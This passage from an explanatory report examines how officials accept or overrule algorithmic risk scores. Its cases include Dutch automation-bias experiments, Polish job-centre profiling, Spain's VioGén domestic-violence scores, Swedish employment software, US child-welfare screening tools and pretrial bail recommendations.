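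The first experiment took place in February 2020 with 605 citizens, and the second in March 2020 with 904 others. In the second, the lowest-scoring teacher had a Dutch surname for some participants and a Moroccan one, El Amrani, for the rest. This tested selective adherence, people's tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches what they already believe about a person or group. The third experiment, in February 2021, repeated the second with 1,345 civil servants.

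| Share who let the lowest-scoring teacher go | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Study 2, citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| – teacher with Dutch name | 10.6% | 6.2% |
| – teacher with Moroccan name | 11.6% | 12.9% |
| Study 3, civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |
| – teacher with Dutch name | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| – teacher with Moroccan name | 2.7% | 7.1% |

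(The rows on names include only participants of Dutch descent.)

Large majorities in every group overruled the score and chose to dismiss the teacher with the worst evaluation. Citizens followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the human experts, at 11.1% and 10.5% in the first two studies combined. Civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often. None of the three studies found the kind of automation bias Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for, a greater readiness to follow an algorithm than a human adviser when other evidence contradicts both.

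Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's evidence for selective adherence comes from study 2. Across both kinds of advice, 12.3% of participants (47 people) let the low-scoring teacher go when she had a Moroccan name, and 8.6% (35 people) did when she had a Dutch one. The difference is significant at the usual threshold in a one-sided test (p = 0.04) but not in a two-sided test (p = 0.08). They justify the one-sided test by saying they predicted the direction in advance.

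Almost all of the difference also comes from the people who received expert advice, among whom the share rose from 6.2% to 12.9%. Among those who received the algorithm's advice, it rose by one percentage point. The difference between the two groups could itself be due to chance, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence applies to both sources. The data are compatible with that conclusion but provide almost no evidence of selective adherence for algorithms alone. They do make it unlikely that an algorithm's apparent neutrality encourages people to act on their prejudices, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also set out to test.

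In study 3 the pattern reversed. Civil servants were less likely to let the low-scoring teacher go when she had a Moroccan name, by 5.0% to 8.3%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to the scandal. The survey went out in February 2021, after a parliamentary report on the scandal in December and the government's resignation in January. A third of the civil servants named the affair when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between algorithm and experts was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and no longer significant.

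The scandal is a plausible explanation for the distrust of algorithms, although the smaller group would also have made a real difference harder to detect. Its role in the reversal on names is less directly supported. Civil servants may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially as a panel with links to the government had invited them. They may also differ from citizens because of their training or experience. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider both possibilities and favour the scandal as the explanation, but they had not tested civil servants before it, so they cannot show that it changed anyone's behaviour or how long any effect lasted.

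### What the result on automation bias covers

Much of the apparent conflict between these results and the flight simulator experiments arises because the experiments made different comparisons. Skitka and colleagues had some students work without the aid, so they could count the errors it caused. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm with human experts, because earlier studies of risk scores could not show whether people were responding to an algorithm or to any professional-looking number. But this comparison would still have shown no difference if participants had relied far too heavily on both sources.

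The experiments also had no group that chose without a score, so they cannot show how much the scores influenced people. The influence was probably small. In study 1, 11.5% of those with algorithmic advice let the lowest-scoring teacher go, and 11.2% let the third teacher go, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. Some who seemed to follow the score may have been careless or had other reasons.

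It was also easy to notice that the score might be wrong, because the written evaluation was next to it in the same small table. The students in the simulator could see the right answer too, but they had another task to do at the same time. A benefits reviewer often had to write to a parent and wait for documents before she had any evidence to check a risk score against.

Participants made a single decision about three people, with no other cases to hurry them. An official who has seen a system be right hundreds of times may also stop checking it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that pilots and doctors defer more to automation because they have long worked with reliable systems, and warn that civil servants could come to do the same.

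Nobody knows which teacher should have been let go, so the majority who overruled the score may also have been showing either sound judgement or under-reliance. The scores were supposedly 95% accurate, while the personnel officer's evaluations came with no accuracy figure, so someone who believed the 95% had a good reason to follow the score. However, it is unclear what 95% accuracy means for a score from 1 to 10, which is a good reason to be sceptical. In the first two studies, overruling the score was not algorithm aversion, because participants rejected the experts' scores just as often. The civil servants in study 3 did discount the algorithm in particular.

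The first two studies combined exclude a large difference between how often people followed the algorithm and how often they followed the experts, but not a difference of a few percentage points. People followed the experts in 10.5% of cases, and the 95% confidence interval is compatible with their following the algorithm in about 8% to 15%. A difference of a few percentage points could affect many people in a system that handles tens of thousands of cases.

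### Police officers and professional intuition

Officials also have beliefs about their work that are unrelated to ethnic stereotypes. In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested whether Dutch police officers trust an AI more when it agrees with their professional judgement. Automation bias would lead officers to accept the advice either way, while confirmation bias would lead them to favour advice they already agree with.

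In May 2021, 124 officers completed a total of 294 scenarios about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each scenario, they chose one of two locations to help close off the area. A mock AI, modelled on a system the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one location. Earlier interviews with officers had established which location most of them would find sensible. For example, cash machine robbers usually flee in fast cars by motorway, so the natural choice was the location near the motorway. The AI recommended either the natural choice or the other one at random, with or without a short explanation.

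Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. Trust averaged about 5.3 when the advice matched professional judgement, with or without an explanation. When the advice contradicted it, trust averaged 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. Only the effect of agreement was statistically significant, though a larger sample might have shown a small effect of explanations. This weakens the case that explaining an AI's advice will persuade officials to accept it when they don't expect it.

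Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust and follow advice that confirms what they already thought, but their evidence is clearer for trust than for following. Their main results show a weak link between trusting a recommendation and following it, but do not compare how often officers followed advice that matched their views with how often they followed advice that didn't. Based on their estimates of how much matching advice raises trust and how strongly trust predicts following, the extra trust would raise an officer's chance of following the advice from 50% to only about 52%. Agreement may also affect choices directly, because an officer who already prefers a location will often choose it whatever the AI recommends. Some officers received no recommendation, and their choices could have shown what officers choose unaided, but the researchers left this group out of the analysis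 because it did not fit their hypotheses.

Officers rated even contradictory advice above the scale's midpoint of 4, so they hardly dismissed it. It can be reasonable to trust advice more when it fits one's experience. If robbers nearly always take the motorway, a system that recommends a different road is more likely to be wrong than one that recommends the motorway. Whether the officer's preference improves the decision depends on how good her intuition is, which the experiment could not measure because it had no correct location.

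Favouring answers that match one's expectations is more dangerous when those expectations are prejudiced. An official who expects foreign applicants to make more mistakes is more likely to question a model when it flags a Dutch family than when it flags a foreign one. Suppose a model wrongly flags 50 Dutch and 50 foreign families, and reviewers clear 40 of the Dutch families but only 20 of the foreign ones. The review corrects 60% of the errors, which looks like effective oversight, but it raises the foreign share of the families still wrongly under suspicion from half to three-quarters.

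Correcting the model would not necessarily solve this. Selten and colleagues point out that officials may resist a fairer system's advice precisely because it no longer matches their expectations. The Dutch benefits office, whose staff assessed the old model's selections by hand, still relies on manual review. In December 2024 it was testing a new selection model for rent benefit, and *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* states that staff must always assess by hand the applications that a model selects.

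## Risk scores that staff rarely change: employment offices and Spanish police

The Dutch model selected applications for staff to check, but staff still made the decision on the benefit. Software in Polish job centres and Spanish police stations assigns each person a category that determines what help they get unless an official changes it. Officials in both countries could change the category but seldom did. Caseworkers at the Swedish employment service overrode their software more often, and an economist has measured what happened to the jobseekers.

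### Poland's three profiles

Poland's labour ministry introduced its profiling system in May 2014, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. A clerk interviewed each unemployed person at a computer. Eticas' *Polish Ministry of Labour and Social Policy profiles unemployed people* describes 24 questions that measured the person's "distance from the labour market" and readiness to work. The answers were fixed in advance. For the main obstacle to returning to work, the clerk had to pick one of 22 options, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. Each item scored 0 to 8 points, as GISWatch reports, and the software used the total to assign the person one of three profiles.

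| Profile | Intended for | Help available | Share of unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People close to finding work | Mainly job offers and careers advice | 2% |
| II | People who needed some support | The widest range, including training and apprenticeships | 65% |
| III | People furthest from the labour market | A narrow set of programmes | 33% |

According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in profile III, so some of the people with the greatest difficulties had the least access to help. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* reports that the ministry repeatedly refused to release the criteria to researchers, activists or the public. Without the criteria, people in profile III had little basis for challenging their classification.

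Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group that studied the system, reported from ministry data that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The group's explanation was that clerks had little time to consider the result, feared repercussions from their supervisors, and believed that the computer was objective. These reasons call for different remedies, because a lighter caseload would give clerks more time but would do little for those who feared repercussions.

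In the government's own evaluation, which AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Many offices evidently thought poorly of the tool but left its results unchanged, so belief in the computer's objectivity can hardly be the only reason. HIIG adds that the rules made a profile difficult to change.

The official figure may also miss some disagreement. A clerk who foresaw a bad result could have chosen a different obstacle from the list of 22, and the ministry would have counted the resulting profile as accepted. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happened.

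Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal, objecting mainly that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the tool could use. The tribunal ruled against the system on those procedural grounds, rather than on whether clerks were exercising any judgement, and job centres stopped using it in 2019.

### How Spanish police score the risk of another attack

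VioGén, which Spain's interior ministry launched in 2007, estimates the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will attack her again. Police use it throughout Spain except in Catalonia and the Basque Country. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, an officer answered 35 questions about each case, such as whether the man had used a weapon or shown controlling behaviour. The software weighted the answers differently and assigned one of five risk levels: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme.

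The risk level determines how much protection a woman gets. A woman at extreme risk gets police protection around the clock, while one at low risk may get little more than follow-up calls. Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets the current rules, also requires police to reassess an extreme case within 72 hours, a high one within seven days and a medium one within 30. Officers can raise the level if they have evidence that the form does not capture, but they cannot lower it.

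In January 2022 police near Madrid accepted a low risk score for Lobna Hemid, whose husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. He killed her seven weeks later. Her neighbours, who had heard her screams, told the Times that police had not interviewed them. When a score is based on a thin investigation, accepting it is a second mistake, which officers can correct only if they notice that the investigation was thin.

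The score can also influence the people who are meant to check it. In 2016 VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman's risk as negligible after her husband punched and choked her. A judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk and protect her adequately.

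### The 95% acceptance rate

Officials told the Times that police accept about 95% of VioGén's scores. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm auditor Eticas, takes the same figure from a 2014 publication. Eticas also writes that 95% of officers chose not to alter the score, which is a different claim, because if police accept 95% of scores, every officer might change one in 20, or a few officers might make all the changes.

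Where officers can only raise a score, the acceptance rate includes every case in which they thought the score was too high but could not lower it. The rate also reflects the extra work that a change creates. Each level carries compulsory protective measures, so raising a score immediately adds to the unit's work. If the unit lacks the staff, the officer must inform her superiors and record the problem in the system. A police union said that some officers were each responsible for more than 100 women. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers question the score less as their workload grows. This fits these incentives, but the audit did not test it.

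Officers also face some pressure to change scores. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, told the Times that people credit the system when it succeeds and blame human monitoring when it fails. An officer might therefore raise a score to protect herself. But officers leave 95% of scores unchanged, so this fear of blame does not seem to prevail in most cases.

The ministry did not accept Eticas' offer of a free, confidential internal audit, so Eticas studied the system from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that 80% of the women interviewed had problems with the system and only 35% knew their risk score. Women who reach researchers through a support group may not be typical. Their accounts are useful evidence of how police treat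 victims but cannot show how often the scores are wrong.

The Times used judicial reports to find the risk scores of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. Of these women, 55 (56%) had been rated at negligible or low risk. Women at those two levels made up 83% of active cases in 2024, so about 81 of the 98 would have been rated that way if the scores were unrelated to the risk of being killed. The comparison is rough because it sets 12 years of killings against the caseload at one moment, and because extra protection may have saved some women with higher scores. It suggests that VioGén distinguishes between levels of danger but still gives low ratings to many women who are later killed.

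### The ministry's replies and the new rules

The interior ministry answered that killings are too rare to predict accurately, since about 0.03% of the 814,000 women reported as victims since 2007 were killed. It also objected to judging VioGén by the risk scores of women who died, because some killings came more than a year after the first assessment and others were committed by a different partner. Both points are fair, but the ministry declined to disclose the scores of all 247 women killed after an assessment. Those scores would have let outsiders check how much the objections matter.

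The main defence of VioGén was that repeat attacks had fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. VioGén may well have contributed, since it gave police a common procedure and regular deadlines. But courts, laws and willingness to report violence could also have changed, and there is no comparison group. Even if VioGén greatly reduced repeat attacks, that would not show whether officers correct the score when it is wrong.

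The ministry announced a new version, VioGén 2, in January 2025, and its rules took effect on 30 June that year. Officials called the update long planned, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The new version removes the lowest risk level, "negligible", leaving low, medium, high and extreme. Judges can therefore no longer cite a "negligible" risk, though "low" may reassure people in much the same way. Police must enter more information and have up to 72 hours to complete the first assessment. According to the instruction, the officer makes the final decision, whether or not she agrees with the score, and the software does not learn or adjust its own thresholds.

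The officials in charge also said they planned to add questions about attempted strangulation, attacks during pregnancy, digital violence and threats to kill the children (El País, *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo*, 2026). A university team in Elche is recalibrating the system and testing AI techniques. Its director said the ministry had ruled out letting an algorithm decide alone (El Español, *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas*, 2026). By September 2026 police were following 111,166 active and supervised cases (Baena, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia*, 2026). The next government will have to launch the new protocol, because the ministry preparing it is now a caretaker (Borraz, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, 3 December 2026).

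### What would show over-reliance

To judge over-reliance from an acceptance rate, we need to know how many of the scores were wrong. Suppose experts who have not seen the scores reread 1,000 randomly chosen VioGén files and conclude that 150 of the women belonged at a higher risk level. If officers changed only 50 of the 1,000 scores, their acceptance rate was 95%. Even if every change was correct, they followed at least 100 of the 150 wrong scores, an over-reliance rate of at least 67%. If the experts found only 20 such women, officers could have caught every error with the same acceptance rate.

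The same reasoning applies to Poland, where clerks changed fewer than 1% of profiles. If just 5% of profiles were wrong, clerks left at least 80% of the errors uncorrected. Over-reliance there is therefore quite likely, but the 5% error rate is an assumption.

About 14% of women rated low risk reported further harm, but a later attack does not by itself show that the score was wrong. The police manual, Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020), defines the score as an estimate of probability and not a prediction, so some attacks will follow even if every score was the best estimate possible on the evidence.

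Outcomes also depend on what the police do. If an officer raises a woman's score and no attack follows, either the patrols prompted by the higher score worked or she was never in much danger. Researchers can separate these explanations only if similar people get different decisions for reasons unrelated to their risk. Agudo's suggestion that officials record their own judgement before they see the score would not solve this problem, but it would show when the score had changed someone's mind.

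### Swedish caseworkers who do overrule

Data from the Swedish employment service come close to providing the missing comparison. The service's software predicts whether a jobseeker will find work within six months, and recommends either searching alone or joining a programme such as coaching or training. Jobseekers book a time slot without knowing which caseworker they will get, so chance largely decides whether they meet one who often overrules the software. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, used this near-random assignment to study 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022.

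Caseworkers departed from 13.5% of recommendations overall. They overruled 9.3% of recommendations to search for work alone, but 53.7% of the much less common recommendations to join a programme. The 53.7% figure may be somewhat too high, because Rambjer had to infer some decisions from whether a person started a programme within three months. Overruling was harder when a caseworker wanted to move someone into job search assistance, the coaching that private firms provide, because this required a committee's approval.

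The departures made the allocation worse on average. If a caseworker reserves programmes for the people who need them most, those she leaves to search alone should do well. Rambjer estimates that the share of this group who found full-time work within six months was 1.3 percentage points lower than if the software had chosen the same number of people. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the software, even though it classified only 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification.

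Employment across all jobseekers also suffered slightly. The share in full-time work after six months was about 1.4 percentage points lower for a caseworker who departed from the recommendations at the average rate than for one who never did. After 12 months the estimated effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant, and Rambjer had data for fewer than half the jobseekers. Some training may also take more than a year to help people find work.

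Caseworkers had to give a reason when they rejected a recommendation for job search assistance. These reasons suggest that the caseworkers had information the software lacked.

| Reason for letting the jobseeker search alone | Cases | Full-time work within six months, compared with random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Had some work already or a job about to start | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 points |
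| Already getting help from a job-transition organisation | 295 | −16.5 points |
| Sat on a company's board | 448 | −17.5 points |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 points |

When caseworkers departed from the risk score because they expected someone to find work, they tended to be right. Many other departures had different reasons. Sometimes caseworkers were applying a rule, such as one that made company board members ineligible for a programme. They also let people decline, which may have respected their wishes, but those people had poor prospects of finding work on their own.

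When caseworkers departed from the software's recommendations, they narrowed the gap between immigrants and people born in Sweden. The software recommended programmes to 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of the Swedish-born, a larger difference than Rambjer thinks their chances of finding work justify. Caseworkers' decisions changed the shares to 15.3% and 12.7%. But the departures were associated with lower employment among the Swedish-born after six months, and had no clear effect on employment among immigrants.

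In April 2023 the service introduced a more accurate model and let caseworkers overrule it in any direction without approval. Rambjer's results come from before that change, so they cannot show whether the added discretion has helped. In her data, the caseworkers who outperformed the software overruled it less often than their colleagues. They were not more experienced or better paid, so a manager could not have identified them by seniority.

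## American judges and child-welfare screeners who overrule risk scores

Swedish caseworkers overruled their software often enough for an economist to measure the effect, which was slightly harmful. In the United States, researchers have studied the staff who decide which reports of child abuse to investigate and the judges who decide whether a defendant goes free before trial. Mistakes by these two groups can do more harm than the caseworkers' mistakes, and both groups often overrule risk scores. Screeners seem to have helped children by doing so, while most judges in one large study did worse than the algorithm. Much of the difference depends on whether the person had useful information that the score left out.

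### How Allegheny County scores a call

When someone phones the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which sends an investigator to the family, or to screen it out. The law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as sexual abuse. For the rest, the worker has the caller's account and the county's records on the family. Those records contain hundreds of items, including earlier welfare cases and criminal history, and the worker can hardly review them all for every call.

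In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses these records to score each child in a report. One statistical model estimates how likely the child is to be placed outside the home, and another estimates how likely the child is to be reported again. The tool converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child on either model. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool also shows a "mandatory screen-in" flag, but the worker can still screen out the report if a supervisor approves.

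The tool changed which families the county investigated. In a later paper on the tool, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the county investigated 77% of the reports that qualified for the flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the others, down from 61%. Investigators also offered services or reopened an earlier case in 33% of the reports they looked into, up from 25%.

### A fault that produced wrong scores

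After the launch, live queries to the county's databases sometimes wrongly returned zero, so the tool calculated some scores from incomplete histories. The county discovered and disclosed the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues then calculated what each score should have been and compared it with the one the worker had seen. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high. Researchers could not ethically have run this as an experiment, because it would have meant giving staff false scores for real children.

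Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent investigators to almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and to about 30% of the others. If they had simply followed the displayed score, reports with the same score would have had the same chance of an investigation. More than half of the investigated families whose score should have been higher then received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. Even when a placement score was more than 12 points too low, so that a flag was missing, screeners investigated about as often as when the flag appeared.

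The screeners do not seem to have noticed the fault. They could still recognise a worrying report, whatever its score, because they knew what the caller had said and the correct records were still in the county's system.

However, the fault did not affect reports at random. A false zero makes no difference to a family with no history, but it can lower the score of a family with a long one. Reports that were scored too low were therefore probably more serious than average. The later paper found that their odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times those of reports with the same corrected score and no error. If screeners had only been compensating for the error, the odds should have been about equal, so these families probably had problems that even the corrected score missed. The episode is good evidence that screeners did not follow scores blindly, but weaker evidence of how many random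 errors they would catch.

### When disagreeing needs a supervisor

The evidence on scores that were too high is less reassuring. Screeners investigated 66% of all reports that displayed a flag, and 57% of those that displayed one by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues took the gap as a sign that screeners could tell mistaken flags from correct ones. But the later analysis contained only 41 reports with a mistaken flag, and in a sample of about that size a gap of nine percentage points could easily be due to chance.

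After adjusting for the type of allegation, the month and the individual call worker, De-Arteaga and colleagues estimated that a mistaken flag multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.5. The result did not meet their significance threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.02). Investigations that followed mistaken flags also appeared less likely to lead to services, which suggests that some were unnecessary. The team concluded that screeners showed a slight tendency to automation bias when overruling the tool required a supervisor's approval, and found little sign of it when scores were too high but carried no flag.

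Another explanation is that screeners found it easier to send an investigator than to ask a supervisor to approve an override. A screener who complied with a flag they thought was wrong would not be showing automation bias in the strict sense, although the family would still be investigated. The approval rule may prevent careless overrides of correct flags, but it also discourages screeners from correcting mistaken ones.

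Screeners also kept racial and income gaps smaller than they would have been if the county had investigated the highest-scoring reports automatically.

| Share of reports investigated | Before the tool | Screeners with the tool | Score alone (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
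| Other neighbourhood | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The racial gap was 9 points both before the tool and with it, but would have been 15 points under the score alone. The actual gap was smaller than that because screeners also considered other information, not because they followed the score more readily for one race than another. This does not prove that their decisions were better, since nobody knows what the gap would be if every child who needed a visit got one.

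### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county that tested whether a similar tool protects children. Teams of about five social workers met there each weekday morning to review new reports. From November 2020 to March 2022, they could look up a score only for randomly chosen households. The trial covered 4,681 children. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted whether the county would remove a child from home within two years. Teams did not have to consult it, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

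Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although this could be chance (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in that group (p = 0.046). All six kinds were less frequent, but none of the differences was significant on its own at the usual 5% level. Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures in advance but not how they would combine them. The results are promising, but a second trial of the same size could strengthen or overturn them.

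The teams achieved this by sending investigators to more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health. They were not following the score, since they investigated no more families overall and no more of those with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the score saved them effort in reconstructing the family's history and left them more attention for the current allegation and for what had changed at home, which is close to what Simon wanted from an information system.

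The score did not account for the current allegation. A child with no history might get a low score even when the caller clearly alleged sexual abuse, which state law required the agency to investigate. A family with a long history might get a high score even when the new complaint did not amount to abuse or neglect under the law. The team knew what had been alleged, so in both cases it should depart from the score. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the score alone would have done. They could not test this directly because letting the algorithm decide alone was legally and practically impossible.

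The trial also offers tentative evidence that a score can correct people's decisions. Teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median risk than other children at similar risk, but the rates were similar when teams had the score. Only 170 Black children took part, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

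### Kentucky's reform and the pull of a recommendation

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial and whether he must first pay bail. Risk scores predict whether he will miss a court date or be arrested again. Their supporters hoped that judges would use them to release many more people without increasing crime.

In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a risk score. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that releases rose only modestly and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Forecasts of a reform's benefits will therefore be too optimistic if they assume full compliance.

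In a 2019 study of Kentucky described by De-Arteaga and colleagues, the economist Alex Albright found that the racial gap in detention grew after the reform for two reasons. First, judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, which could widen the statewide gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. Second, judges overruled low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which resembles the selective adherence tested in the Dutch experiments.

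Recommendations can influence judges separately from the predictions behind them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that a judge who follows the algorithm's advice to release someone can expect less blame if the person released commits a crime.

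Judges facing elections appear to respond to the same fear of blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges in competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their compliance returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little. These judges responded to accountability to voters by complying more, with no clear benefit, whereas earlier experiments had suggested that people check a machine more carefully when they must answer for a decision.

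### How many judges beat the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), by the same three economists, gives the most detailed estimate of whether judges' overrides help. It covers a large mid-Atlantic city whose judges received risk scores, a recommendation and a report on each defendant. Between October 2016 and March 2020, the judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from NBER, which issued the paper.

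A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one, however well she chooses whom to release. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if she had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

Some of those 80% were people she had detained, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. Because cases reached judges almost at random, the economists could estimate this from judges who release nearly everyone below a given score. Those judges' cases show roughly how everyone below that score would behave if released, and a statistical extrapolation covers the few whom even these judges detain. Without this extrapolation, the data would be compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the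 algorithm.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher on average than under the algorithm at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. Nearly 70% of all the judges made overrides that were no better than random. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the *Review of Economic Studies* version.

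Aims other than preventing misconduct are unlikely to explain the judges' higher misconduct rate. The law in this city allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the economists looked at missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes separately, and across defendants of different races and ages. This evidence cannot exclude every private preference, and a judge with other aims could have a higher rate without having judged badly.

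### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, appears to point the other way. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, which calculates risk scores from a defendant's age and criminal history and turns them into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The judge received the assessment in a random half of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests.

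| | Judge without the assessment | Judge with the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Share of bail recommendations where the judge did not require bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| Share of release recommendations where the judge required bail | 14.9% | 11.4% |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it more often. To learn whether it also improved the decisions, the researchers counted two kinds of error: releasing someone without bail who was then arrested again, and requiring bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. They could observe only the first kind, but random assignment gave them a way round the problem. Let *r* be the share of all defendants whom the judge released without bail and who were then rearrested, and *n* the share whom the judge released and who were not. Let *p* be the unknown share who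 would be rearrested if the judge released everyone without bail. The share who faced bail unnecessarily is everyone who would have stayed out of trouble (1 − *p*) except those already released (*n*). So:

error rate = *r* + (1 − *p*) − *n*

Because the assessment was provided in randomly chosen cases, *p* is about the same in both groups and cancels out when the researchers subtract one error rate from the other. They can therefore estimate the difference without knowing either rate.

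They found no significant difference, even though the judge accepted more of the advice. Always following the recommendation would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions did. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the judge is preferable to the tool alone if one unnecessary bail order is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new arrest. At lower ratios, it is unclear from the data which is better. A 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues reports similar results for missed court dates and stronger ones for violent crime.

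This need not contradict the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm. The Wisconsin tool recommended bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge without it required bail in 25%. A stricter rule will produce more unnecessary bail even if it ranks defendants by risk equally well. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so their results reflect only ranking, while the Wisconsin comparison also reflects strictness. The two studies also used different tools. Grimon and Mills point out that the Wisconsin trial evaluated only one judge, who may have been unusually good. The published results are also interim and cover about 40% of the trial's cases.

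*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar, larger trial in four Utah counties. Across 9,855 first arrests, judges were much harsher than the same assessment recommended. When it recommended release, judges who had seen it still required cash bail in about 72% of cases, compared with about 80% for judges who had not.

When the assessment recommended release but the judge had not seen it, 14.0% of defendants given bail were rearrested within two years, compared with 9.8% of those released without bail. The judges may have noticed some real differences in risk. But most of the people on whom they imposed bail were not rearrested, and bail itself may have changed how people behaved. Imai and colleagues warn that it is impossible to tell from the raw rates whether the decisions were correct.

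### Information that the score leaves out

Overruling a score is likely to help only if the person knows something relevant that the score does not include. According to an earlier analysis of the Wisconsin trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the judge also had access to a police officer's sworn account of the incident in every case. Defence lawyers sometimes added how long the defendant had lived in the area and whether he had a job or family there. Utah's judges decided from paper files, without a hearing, so they heard none of this from the defence, yet they disagreed with the tool far more often than the Wisconsin judge did.

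Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the assessment's inputs to Llama 3, an older language model, and asked it to decide. It too recommended more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed. But it had no access to the police account or anything said in court, so the test shows little about how well a newer model would do with the full file.

Extra information can also make decisions worse. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each judge's decisions from the information that both the judge and the algorithm had. The best judges did better than their models, which suggests that the other things they noticed were useful. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, and the other things they considered, such as an out-of-state address, mostly added noise.

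In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing that a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate for the unrelated defendants who came next fell by up to about 12 percentage points, according to NBER. The two groups had similar experience and politics, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

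A person may also have good reason to depart from an accurate score. As Imai and colleagues explain, a risk score predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, not whether intervening would help. Bail might prevent one defendant from offending, make no difference to another, and push a third into crime, perhaps because he loses his job. A family with a long history may have a high score, but another visit may achieve little if an investigator visited last month. The Colorado teams seem to have made this distinction, which would explain how they improved children's outcomes without investigating more of the high-scoring families.

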